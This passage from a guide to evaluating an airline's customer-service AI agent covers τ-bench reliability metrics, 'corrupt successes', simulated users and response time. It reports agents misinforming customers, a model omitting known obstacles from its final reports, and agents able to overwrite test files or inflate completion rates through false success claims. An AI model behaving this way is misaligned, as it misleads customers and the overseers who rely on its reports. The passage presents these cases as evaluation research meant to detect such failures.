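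The benchmark has changed since 2024, when GPT-4o had the highest score on the airline tasks, at 35%. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts it to Southeast Asian languages. It uses corrected retail and airline tasks and a judge model for requirements written in plain language. The newest release also covers banking and voice. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same release.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

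An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because its messages and the customer's vary from run to run. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the team runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

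pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(*c*, *k*) is zero when *c* is smaller than *k*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in three out of four attempts at a task, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

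pass@k suits work where someone can discard the failures, such as code that must pass tests. A passenger gets one attempt, so the plain success rate, which is what both formulas give when *k* is 1, describes that passenger's chances. pass^k shows whether the airline can count on the agent to handle the same request properly every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying this, partly because errors can accumulate over a long conversation.

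In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran GPT-5 four times on each retail task. It succeeded in 79% of attempts. If every attempt were independent and every task equally hard, it would have succeeded all four times on 39% of the tasks (0.79⁴). The observed share, called pass^4, was 0.58, so the failures cluster in particular tasks. For example, if GPT-5 always succeeded on half the tasks and succeeded 58% of the time on the other half, its average would be 0.79 and its pass^4 would be 0.56, close to the observed value.

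With exactly four attempts per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks that GPT-5 always completed, and pass@4, published as 0.92, is the share it completed at least once. So GPT-5 always completed 58% of the tasks and never completed 8%. On the remaining 34%, it succeeded in about 62% of attempts.

The 8% amounts to roughly nine tasks, few enough for somebody to read every transcript. Some may be faulty tasks that no agent could pass. Changing the messages can probably help most on tasks where the agent succeeds only sometimes. If a confirmation step raises the average success rate on one such task from 90% to 97%, the chance of four successes in a row rises from 66% to 89%.

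SEATauBench measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the plain success rate. Applied to Cao and colleagues' retail results for four attempts, this gives 0.73 for GPT-5, and 0.68 for Mistral-Large-3 and 0.51 for Kimi-K2-Thinking, the other two models they tested. The ratio is a little unfair to weaker agents, because an agent that succeeds more often also tends to look more consistent. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, the ratio would equal the cube of the success rate, which is 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

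Repeating tasks doesn't replace writing more tasks. With 50 airline tasks, one task that goes from always passing to sometimes failing can lower pass^4 by up to two points, however many times the team runs it.

### Corrupt successes

Cao and colleagues call a success corrupt when the agent reaches the correct end state but breaks the rules or misinforms someone along the way. To find such cases, they separate what the agent read, what it said and what it did, then compare these with each other and with the written policy. Their four main checks ask:

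- whether the agent's statements match the data it had read
- whether its statements about the rules match the policy
- whether its actions comply with the policy
- whether it did what it claimed to have done, and reported what it did

Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered every direct question. GPT-5 was the judge and received the policy, the expected outcome and the full transcript. A success counted only if it passed all six checks.

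| Agent and domain | Success rate | Success rate with six checks | pass^4 | pass^4 with six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

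The share of successes that were corrupt ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral's airline conversations. Mistral completed more retail tasks than Kimi, but Kimi came out ahead once corrupt successes no longer counted. A shop choosing between them on completion alone would have picked Mistral, which misreported the shop's data more often.

In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight and falsely says she is a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but never corrected her. When she asked for more compensation, it passed her to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". GPT-5 got full marks because the check required only that it look up the profile and leave the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the summary would probably have given her compensation she was not entitled to.

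In another conversation, Kimi moved a passenger to the right flight but told him it left at 5 pm, when it left at 11 pm.

Both are failures of messages, as are most of the others. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged. Their tallies add up to 178 errors, 95 of them false or unsupported statements about the data or the rules. A tone rating would have missed these errors, since all three models had perfect tone scores in both domains.

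The number of successes that count as corrupt depends on how strict the rules are. Cao and colleagues' gate is all-or-nothing, so a success can be disqualified by a wrong departure time or an incomplete account of a cancellation rule. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) shows how strict the rules can get. It presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's own prompt and checks conversations against them. For τ-bench's airline, AgentPex found 68 rules about output alone.

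In their example, a passenger with seven reservations asks the agent to cancel two that clash with others. The agent cancels the right two and gets full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent didn't look the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations, and because it remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense". Not checking could matter if a cancellation failed silently. The remark harmed nobody, and a gate that rejected the conversation for it would mostly measure how many rules someone had put in the prompt. For the airline, it seems sensible to disqualify a success if the agent states false amounts, times or rules, or takes unauthorised actions, and to leave style to the quality score.

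Failed tool calls that the agent later repairs also belong in a measure other than task completion. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each tool call was valid when the agent made it. On one test of multi-step tool use, an agent built on GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan and reached the right result 94% of the time, although only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. Even if every clean run succeeded, nearly nine in ten of the others must have recovered. When the agent checked its plan before acting, the share of clean runs rose to 94%. A passenger would notice most repaired calls only as a longer wait. Calls that charge a card or cancel a ticket are different, because the agent can't always undo them.

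### GPT-5 as agent and judge

GPT-5 was one of the three agents in Cao and colleagues' study and also judged all three. If it misreads a baggage rule when serving a customer, it may misread the rule the same way when grading the conversation. It would then miss its own errors more often than the other models' errors.

To test the judge, the researchers compared the agent's actions with the expected ones whenever the judge reported an unnecessary or forbidden action. This confirmed about 90% of the reports. They checked 150 other verdicts by hand and agreed with 89%. The judge had also called 131 airline successes corrupt, and the researchers confirmed 94 to 95% of these for each model. That leaves GPT-5 with 30 confirmed corrupt successes out of about 120, which lowers its rate from 27% to 25%.

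These tests mostly show that the judge was usually right when it reported an error. They show little about the errors it missed, and a judge lenient towards its own model would miss errors. Someone would have to check for these by reading a sample of the successes it approved. Until then, GPT-5's 27% could well be too low.

The change in ranking between Mistral and Kimi is more reliable, because the judge was grading two models other than itself. GPT-5's lead over both also appears in the plain success rates, which do not depend on its six checks. All three models date from 2025, so current agents may have quite different rates. The airline can avoid most of the self-grading problem by using a judge from a different model family than its agent.

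### Final messages that leave out obstacles

An agent can also fail at part of a task and write as if it had finished. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section headed "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, refers to "known obstacles", so the models had met these problems and not mentioned them.

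A message can leave out a failure without containing a false sentence. Suppose a passenger asks the agent to move a flight and keep the same aisle seat. The agent moves the flight, but the seating system returns an error, and the agent writes, "Your flight is now on Friday at 14:10." A judge that checks each claim in the message will find nothing wrong. The judge also has to list each request and error in the record, then check that the message mentions every one the agent didn't resolve.

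The completion rate doesn't capture this difference. Suppose both of the airline's versions complete 900 of 1,000 requests. The long version reports 80 of its 100 failures to the passenger, and the short version reports 40. The short version therefore leaves 60 passengers with a wrong idea of their booking, compared with 20 for the long version. Passengers who know that a request failed can at least phone the airline before they travel.

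The team can measure this before release by planting obstacles, such as a failing payment tool or a fare missing from the database, and recording how often the final message mentions them. The short version is probably more at risk, because one sentence leaves little room to explain what went wrong. Prompt instructions can help, and those OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The airline could keep its one-sentence limit for successes and lift it whenever part of a request fails.

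### Raising the rate without helping anyone

When the completion check depends on the agent's own reports, false reports can raise the completion rate. If the airline counts a conversation as complete when the agent marks it as resolved, an agent that marks more conversations will score higher. The same can happen when a judge model reads only the messages, or when the airline surveys passengers right after the agent tells them everything is done. Choosing the prompt with the highest completion rate then favours prompts that make the agent confidently announce success.

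The definition of a task offers another way. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations the agent resolves 700 requests, transfers 200 to a person and loses 100 passengers who give up. The airline could report any of these rates:

| How the airline counts | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Resolved requests out of all conversations | 70% |
| Passengers who gave up also count as resolved | 80% |
| Transfers do not count as tasks | 87.5% |
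| Both of the above | 100% |

Each choice can be defended. A transfer may be the right decision, and some passengers who go silent have found what they needed. But a team that can change the definition after seeing the results can report almost any rate it wants. The two prompts also affect these groups differently. The long version asks a question that passengers can leave unanswered, so counting silence as success would raise its completion rate whenever a passenger gives up at that point.

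Messages can also raise the completion rate by driving away passengers with hard requests. Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard, and the agent completes 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 70%. Then a new opening message says that complicated changes are best made by phone, and half the passengers with hard requests leave before stating them. The rate rises to 77%, but for every 100 passengers who open the chat, the agent now completes 57 or 58 requests instead of 70. Counting everyone who opens the chat, or reporting separate rates for easy and hard requests, makes the loss visible.

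Benchmarks can have the same flaw. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the original τ-bench airline tasks were impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response leaves the database as it was, so an agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, more than the agent built on GPT-4o. In the retail part, only 6% of tasks had this flaw. A few other tasks required the reply to include particular text from the database, and an agent could pass those by pasting in the whole database.

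A prompt that makes the agent refuse more often will do well on the impossible tasks, regardless of how it does on the others. When comparing prompts, the team should therefore report tasks that call for an action separately from tasks that call for a refusal.

τ-bench is not unusual. Zhu and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the files that tested its work and score 100% without solving anything. Errors can also lower scores. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks had broken because real websites had changed, which cost one agent 28 percentage points.

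The researchers turned these findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Several items apply directly to the airline's own tests: clearing old data before each task, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, accepting every correct end state, and checking that nothing else changed. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. An easy first step is to run one agent that does nothing and another that repeats everything it can read. If either scores more than a few per cent, the team should fix the tasks before comparing prompts.

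### Refusals, advice and changes of mind

Sometimes the best message leads to no completed task. If a passenger wants to change a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed, the agent should refuse. The database then looks the same as it would if the agent had crashed or been rude. A good refusal differs in its message, which gives a true reason and any alternative that the rules permit. In one τ-bench conversation, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, and the agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

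Cao and colleagues describe a case in which the completion check failed to account for an alternative the agent offered. A simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change it, then to add insurance. The rules forbade all three. The agent refused each time and offered a new booking on the date she wanted, for $186. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The agent got full marks because the database had not changed. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero, because the task's author had expected only refusals.

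That conversation still had a fault that the state check missed. Early on, the agent tried to transfer her to a colleague although she had said she didn't want that.

Passengers also change their minds. In the long version, the airline's agent states the fare difference before changing the booking, and some people will decide that Friday isn't worth another $90. A completion check that compares the booking with the original request records a failure, although the message gave them the information they needed to decide. With the short version, the agent would have changed the booking and the check would have recorded a success. Some passengers who leave without confirming are therefore well served, so the team should count those who say no separately from those who just stop replying.

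In the database, most of the ways a conversation can end look alike:

| How the conversation ends | Booking record | What the messages should have done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes the change | Changed as the passenger meant | Reported the change and its cost correctly |
| The agent refuses correctly | Unchanged | Given the true reason and any permitted alternative |
| The passenger declines the terms | Unchanged | Stated the terms correctly |
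| The agent transfers the passenger | Unchanged | Given the colleague accurate facts |
| The agent answers a question | Unchanged | Answered it correctly |
| The passenger gives up | Unchanged | Shown a way forward |

Requests for advice have no end state to check. A passenger may ask which fare to buy if their plans could change, and then book a week later, book with another airline or stay at home. Bookings are easy to count, but using them as the measure of success would favor prompts that make the agent push sales. The agent might recommend the flexible fare to everyone, or play down the conditions of the cheap one. The team can instead check that the agent gave correct facts about each fare and asked what it needed to know, and use a quality score for the rest. It should leave these conversations out of the completion rate, provided it decides which ones count as advice from the passenger's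 first request, before seeing how they end.

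## Testing with simulated users before release

Every check described so far needs someone to play the passenger. Trying ten prompts on fifty tasks, four times each, takes 2,000 conversations, and few teams can recruit people for that whenever they edit a line of a prompt. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), an Amazon study of testing with simulated users, puts the cost at a few cents per conversation when a language model plays the user. The model receives a goal and some facts, such as a name and a booking, and writes the passenger's side of the chat. Often it also rates the agent afterwards, as a customer would in a survey.

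Either job can go wrong without the other. Unrealistic turns give the agent the wrong test, and unrealistic ratings give it the wrong mark.

### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran τ-bench with 451 people playing the customer instead of a simulator. Three groups of participants each covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer on those tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

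To compare the models with people, the researchers built the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour by counting features of the user's messages. If a feature has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is:

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. The other two scores cover task outcomes and ratings.

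| Part of the index | What it compares | People with other people | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much detail users give, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
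| Outcomes | The agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the same conversations | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

The simulators were mostly too helpful. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one retail task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for identification with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences.

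The agent looks better when simulated customers are easier to deal with. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and at a higher rate with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its success rate was lower with four models trained specially to imitate users or people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Naous and colleagues that simulated users trained on real conversations substantially lower an assistant's apparent performance. Zhou and colleagues' explanation complicates that finding, because a lower success rate may come from either a realistic user or a confused one.

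The participants were paid to play a role. A passenger with a real ticket at stake might push back harder, so the true gap could be wider.

### Simulated ratings, real ratings and the completion check

Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average model's. Its ratings were higher than people's by 1.11 points on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human, and by 0.83 points on a five-point question about using the agent again. Its ratings of task success were slightly lower than people's. On such short scales, inflated ratings leave little room for a better message to score higher.

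People's judgments were only weakly related to τ-bench's pass-or-fail reward. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that got a fail, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that got a pass. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association, was 0.168 between the reward and people's verdicts (yes, no, or prevented by policy). With 495 conversations, that is probably more than chance, so the paper's word "orthogonal" is slightly too strong. Agreement was highest on refusals, where 81% of the conversations that people classed as prevented by policy got a pass.

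Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the reward, which accepts only one exact end state. Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar mismatch but blame the ratings. Three people rated 150 transcripts without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate of the whole sample. The researchers also tested deliberately degraded versions of an agent, and the version with the highest human rating was one that had been cut off mid-task.

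Both explanations are probably partly right, since some τ-bench tasks are faulty and customers can't see the database. The airline should therefore read the conversations where the check and the rater disagree before trusting either.

### Some users are harder to simulate than others

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. Most groups had about 40 participants.

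The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to its 50% with simulated users. The gap was larger for some groups of tasks, in both directions. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. These larger gaps are partly an artefact, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, so some tasks will have landed at the extremes by luck.

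That artefact doesn't explain the differences between groups, since everyone faced the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates, weighted across difficulty levels, was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower figure comes from only 22 people. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the simulator predicted results less well for young Indian participants than for young speakers of Standard American English, with gaps of 18.9 and 13.0 points.

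Attempts to improve simulators by changing their prompts have had mixed results. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, its predictions improved for Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened for Nigerian ones. Giving it a Kenyan name and city made its predictions for Kenyans 8.6 points worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show doubt and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

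A more elaborate method can make simulated users sound human. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses an automated search to write varied personas, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful older customer. Human judges took these simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, the same rate as for real people, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator. But a simulator that sounds human may not predict how well an agent will do with real people. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) ranked several methods by how human their users seemed and by how well they reproduced the agent's successes and failures with people, and the two rankings differed.

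### What a cooperative user hides

An agent's messages matter most when a conversation is going badly, which happens less often with a cooperative simulated user. For example, a simulated passenger has every fact in its instructions, so it can usually infer what an unclear question is asking for. It also processes a 200-word message as easily as a short one, so it won't miss a fare given on the ninth line.

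Simulated users may also fail to notice missing explanations. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner. One delivered image files, while the other gave only instructions for generating the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Simulated users are an equally mild test of how an agent recovers from errors. In one τ-bench airline task, the agent found the wrong reservation. The human customer answered "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for the confusion and moved on to adding bags. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and traced 62.2% of the human failures to the user, compared with 40% of the simulated ones. Human users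 misunderstood the agent or did only part of what it asked, and clearer messages might have prevented some of those failures.

This could decide the result for the airline. Suppose many passengers write only "move my flight to friday", and the short version misreads 8% of requests. Asking for confirmation, as the long version does, would catch three-quarters of those errors but cause 2% of passengers to leave. The long version would then complete about four more requests in every hundred.

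A simulated passenger instead opens with the booking code, flight number and full date, and says that any fare difference is fine. The share of requests the agent misreads falls to 1%. Confirmation catches only half of these misreadings because the simulator tends to agree with whatever the agent restates. The simulator also never abandons the conversation. The long version's advantage therefore shrinks to one request in 200, which is too small for an ordinary test to detect, and the confirmation looks like a wasted turn.

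The simulator can also overstate the long version's completion rate because it doesn't account for passengers who leave. If 7% of real passengers left at the confirmation, the long version would complete fewer requests than the short one, but the simulated test would still show it slightly ahead.

Some evidence from real conversations suggests that agents prepared for difficult users take more care. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* compares two copies of an agent, one trained on conversations with standard simulated users and the other on a mixture that included the varied personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the second copy took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the first, and averaged 15.2 turns per chat instead of 13.5. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of confirmation, and with roughly 120 chats per agent, the difference may partly be chance.

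### Checking a simulator against a small human sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend broad testing with simulators, followed by a smaller set of tasks that people complete. For the airline, the check could go like this:

1. Choose about 30 tasks, easy and hard, that include plain requests, ambiguous ones, refusals and tool failures.
2. Recruit people from outside the team, including older passengers and people who write in a second language. Give them a goal and facts in a form they can't simply paste into the chat. Assign them at random to the long or the short version, with three people per task and version, for 180 conversations.
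3. Run the simulator on the same tasks with both versions.
4. Compare how much detail the first message contains, how often replies are very short, and how often users object or leave. Compare one half of the people with the other half as well, to see how much variation is normal.
5. Compare completion rates on easy and hard tasks, the causes of failure, and the gap between the two versions.
6. Plant mistakes in some of the agent's messages, such as a confirmation with the wrong date, and count how often people and the simulator object.

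If the team uses these conversations to improve the simulator, it needs new ones from other people to test it again.

A sample of 90 conversations per version can't settle which version is better, because with a success rate near 65%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points. It can still expose bad behaviour in the simulator. If people object to a wrong date in 24 of 30 cases and the simulator objects in 9 of 30, the simulator is unfit for testing confirmations.

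Planting mistakes in simulated users is a useful test because summary scores can miss serious faults. An index built on averages can look right while individual users pursue the wrong goal. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of these faults, and three other published sets of measures each detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but this result is less impressive because they designed the measures and the faults together.

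When a team compares two versions, the simulated users may also differ between them, a problem Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They gave simulated users an age and a sex and had each discuss the same book with an agent that praised it and with one that criticised it. Afterwards they asked about things the agent could not have changed, such as the user's politics, race and whether they already knew the book. The answers differed between the two conditions, though by much less for some models. A language model infers the user's unspecified traits from the conversation, so the airline's long version might produce seasoned travellers and the short one casual flyers. The team can check for this by asking at the end of each chat how often the passenger flies. If the answers differ by version, it should specify that trait in the simulator's instructions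 and run the test again. Lin and colleagues found that adding traits related to the task often reduced drift, while general demographic details sometimes increased it.

### Which comparisons survive an imperfect simulator

Tests with simulated users can usually identify the better agent when the difference in quality is large. Bodhwani and colleagues had simulated users talk to 25 agents and a judge model score the transcripts. The ranking by these scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by task completion, and 0.93 when another model played the user. But when two agents' completion rates were less than ten percentage points apart, the judge scored the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with under 1% when the rates were far apart. Both rankings came from simulated conversations, so they don't show whether conversations with real users would have produced the same order.

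Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by the reactions of simulated users, then checked the ranking against real users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent. The best simulator, from an earlier benchmark called *SimulatorArena* (2025), put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order (a Kendall correlation of 0.67). The simulator whose users behaved most like real ones overall got only 26 right.

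Absolute success rates measured with simulated users are unreliable. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), four assistants had success rates of 13 to 26% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the user and 11 to 44% when the small model Qwen 3 4B did, although their order stayed the same. Estimates of the size of an improvement are also unreliable. *UserArena* (2026) used eight simulators to replay a real A/B test of two ways to rank products. All eight got the direction right, but their estimates ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real effect. Because this was a single test that measured clicks, even the agreement on direction is only modest evidence that simulators can predict which version of an agent will do better in conversations.

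Failures in simulated tests are more informative than successes. If an agent confuses even a patient simulated passenger who has supplied every detail, it will probably confuse real ones, but passing is weak evidence that it can handle someone who writes three words at a time. The airline can use simulated passengers to reject prompts that break bookings or misreport fares, and to compare prompts that ask the same questions and differ only in how they report the result. It has to test the long and short versions on real people, because the choice between them depends on how much passengers volunteer, whether they notice a wrong date and whether they leave.

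## Measuring response time

Waiting doesn't bother simulated users, so tests with them can record how long an agent takes but not how the delay affects real users. To measure response time, the team has to decide when to start and stop timing and how to summarise thousands of different waits. It then has to find out whether a faster agent is better.

### Where the clock stops

The clock usually starts when the user has finished writing or speaking. *StreamingThinker* (2025), for example, defines delay as the time from the last piece of the user's input to the first piece of the answer. A team can stop the clock at four points:

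- time to first text: any text from the agent appears
- time to first useful content: the user reads something that moves the request forward, such as a fare, or a question the agent needs answered
- time to the complete answer: the last word appears
- time to a finished task: the requested outcome exists, counted from the user's first request and including the time the user spends reading and replying

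The apparent size of an improvement can depend on whether response time is measured to the start or the end of the answer. *AURAL* (2026) describes a method that cuts a speech model's reasoning time from about 1.1 seconds to 0.04. The model then starts its answer 21.8 times sooner than a version that reasons in words, but finishes only 4.7 times sooner, because both versions take about the same time to produce each word of the answer.

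Much of an agent's response time passes before the answer begins. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5's median time to first token in one test rose from 0.9 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting to 22.3 seconds at the highest. Using tools adds to the wait. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), agents that looked up financial data with reasoning switched on had median times of 25 to 45 seconds per query. During such a wait, an agent may show nothing, or it may show text that isn't yet an answer, in which case the first text can appear long before the first useful content.

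Software needs a rule to recognise useful content. In *When to Think, When to Speak*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) find the first visible block of text that contains something relevant to the task, skipping a short list of generic acknowledgements. A list like that wouldn't exclude "I'm opening your Friday booking now", which sounds specific but tells the passenger nothing new. The airline could apply a stricter rule and look for the first sentence that states a fact the passenger didn't supply, asks something the task depends on, or reports a completed action. A judge model can find that sentence in a time-stamped transcript, and people can check a sample of its choices.

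### Medians and 95th percentiles

Half of all waits are longer than the median, and 5% are longer than the 95th percentile. A change can improve one of these measures and worsen the other.

Suppose the airline's short version finishes a booking in 12 seconds but misreads 8% of requests, and each misreading takes three more minutes to correct. The long version takes 41 seconds, most of which the passenger spends reading and typing, and it acts on a misreading only 2% of the time. The short version has the better median (12 seconds against 41) and the better average (26 against 45). But its 95th percentile is much worse, at 192 seconds against 41.

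The median response time describes ordinary requests, while the 95th percentile depends on problems in the rest, such as an overloaded server, a failed tool call or a misunderstanding. Storing answers to common questions lowers the median but doesn't help a passenger whose payment tool has to retry three times. The gap can be large even in plain chat. In a collection of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies described below, the median was 6 seconds and the 95th percentile was 43 seconds.

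Slow replies also affect more than 5% of passengers. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being very slow, about a third of passengers who receive eight replies will get at least one very slow reply.

In a test of 200 conversations, the 95th percentile depends on the ten slowest, so it can vary widely by chance. Passengers who leave while waiting can also distort it, because the log may contain no end time for them. Dropping those cases makes the slower version look faster than it is. The team should keep them and record that the wait lasted at least as long as the passenger stayed.

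### A random draw in a French chatbot arena

It is hard to tell from ordinary logs how waiting affects people's opinion of an answer. Long answers take longer to write, hard questions get long answers, and the models that reason most are both slow and good. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a case in which an answer's speed varied by chance, independently of its content.

The case comes from compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture, where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the site began to reuse old answers to save money. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the server chose at random whether to ask it for a new answer or replay one it had already given. New answers were streamed, meaning that they appeared on the screen as the model wrote them. The developers had meant replays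 to appear gradually too, but a fault cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

The replays had much lower latency by any of the definitions above, but voters disliked them. Replays won 22% of the 474 non-tied votes between a replay and a new answer. Comparing answers to the same prompt, Chen and colleagues estimate that being a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9.

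The random draw makes this credible. Within the same model and prompt, replays and new answers went to visitors with similar histories at similar times of day, and the two kinds of answer differed in length by only about 1%. The researchers had to work out from public logs which answers had been eligible for the draw, and the logs omit some conversations, but stricter definitions of eligibility gave nearly the same result.

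They also compared identical texts, using 265 stored answers that had received decisive votes both when new and when the site replayed them. These answers won 57% of those votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Not every showing was randomly assigned, since a text has to be new before it can be replayed. But among the 44 texts whose showings had all been eligible for random assignment, the gap was about the same, with a wider margin of error.

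Voters could also tick reasons for their choice. They were 21 points less likely to call a replay complete than the new answer beside it, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. The pattern held when the researchers compared identical texts. A team that read only those reasons would have looked for faults in the writing.

The penalty is probably smaller for an agent that shows one answer at a time, because part of it came from the contrast with an answer still appearing next to it. When both answers were new, visitors gave 5.6% of them a thumbs-up. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay. The prompts were also unusual, because only repeated ones could trigger a replay. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the eligible answers, and many were simple questions such as the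 capital of France.

One explanation is the labour illusion, which Buell and Norton described in 2011. On simulated travel and dating sites, people who watched a display of the search in progress valued the service more than people who got the same results at once. The increase came from the display, and longer waits with it tended to lower how much people valued the service. A streamed answer might work in the same way by showing effort, or it might just be easier to read than a block of text that appears all at once. The votes are consistent with both explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest telling some readers that software sets the pace, which should weaken the effect if it depends on apparent effort.

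This is a reason for the airline to test how stored answers appear on the screen, but not to slow the agent down, as the same researchers' other results show.

### Slow answers and follow-up questions

Chen and colleagues also examined 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new and streamed. For each answer, they calculated how much longer it took than was typical for that model and length of text. Slower answers did not get detectably more votes. The estimate that best separates the effect of the wait from the effect of the content ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4 when the wait doubles, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest penalty is possible.

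Visitors were less likely to ask a follow-up question when answers were slow. About 23% of visitors asked a second question, and that share fell by 1.3 percentage points with each doubling of the wait. A vote between two slow answers can't measure this effect.

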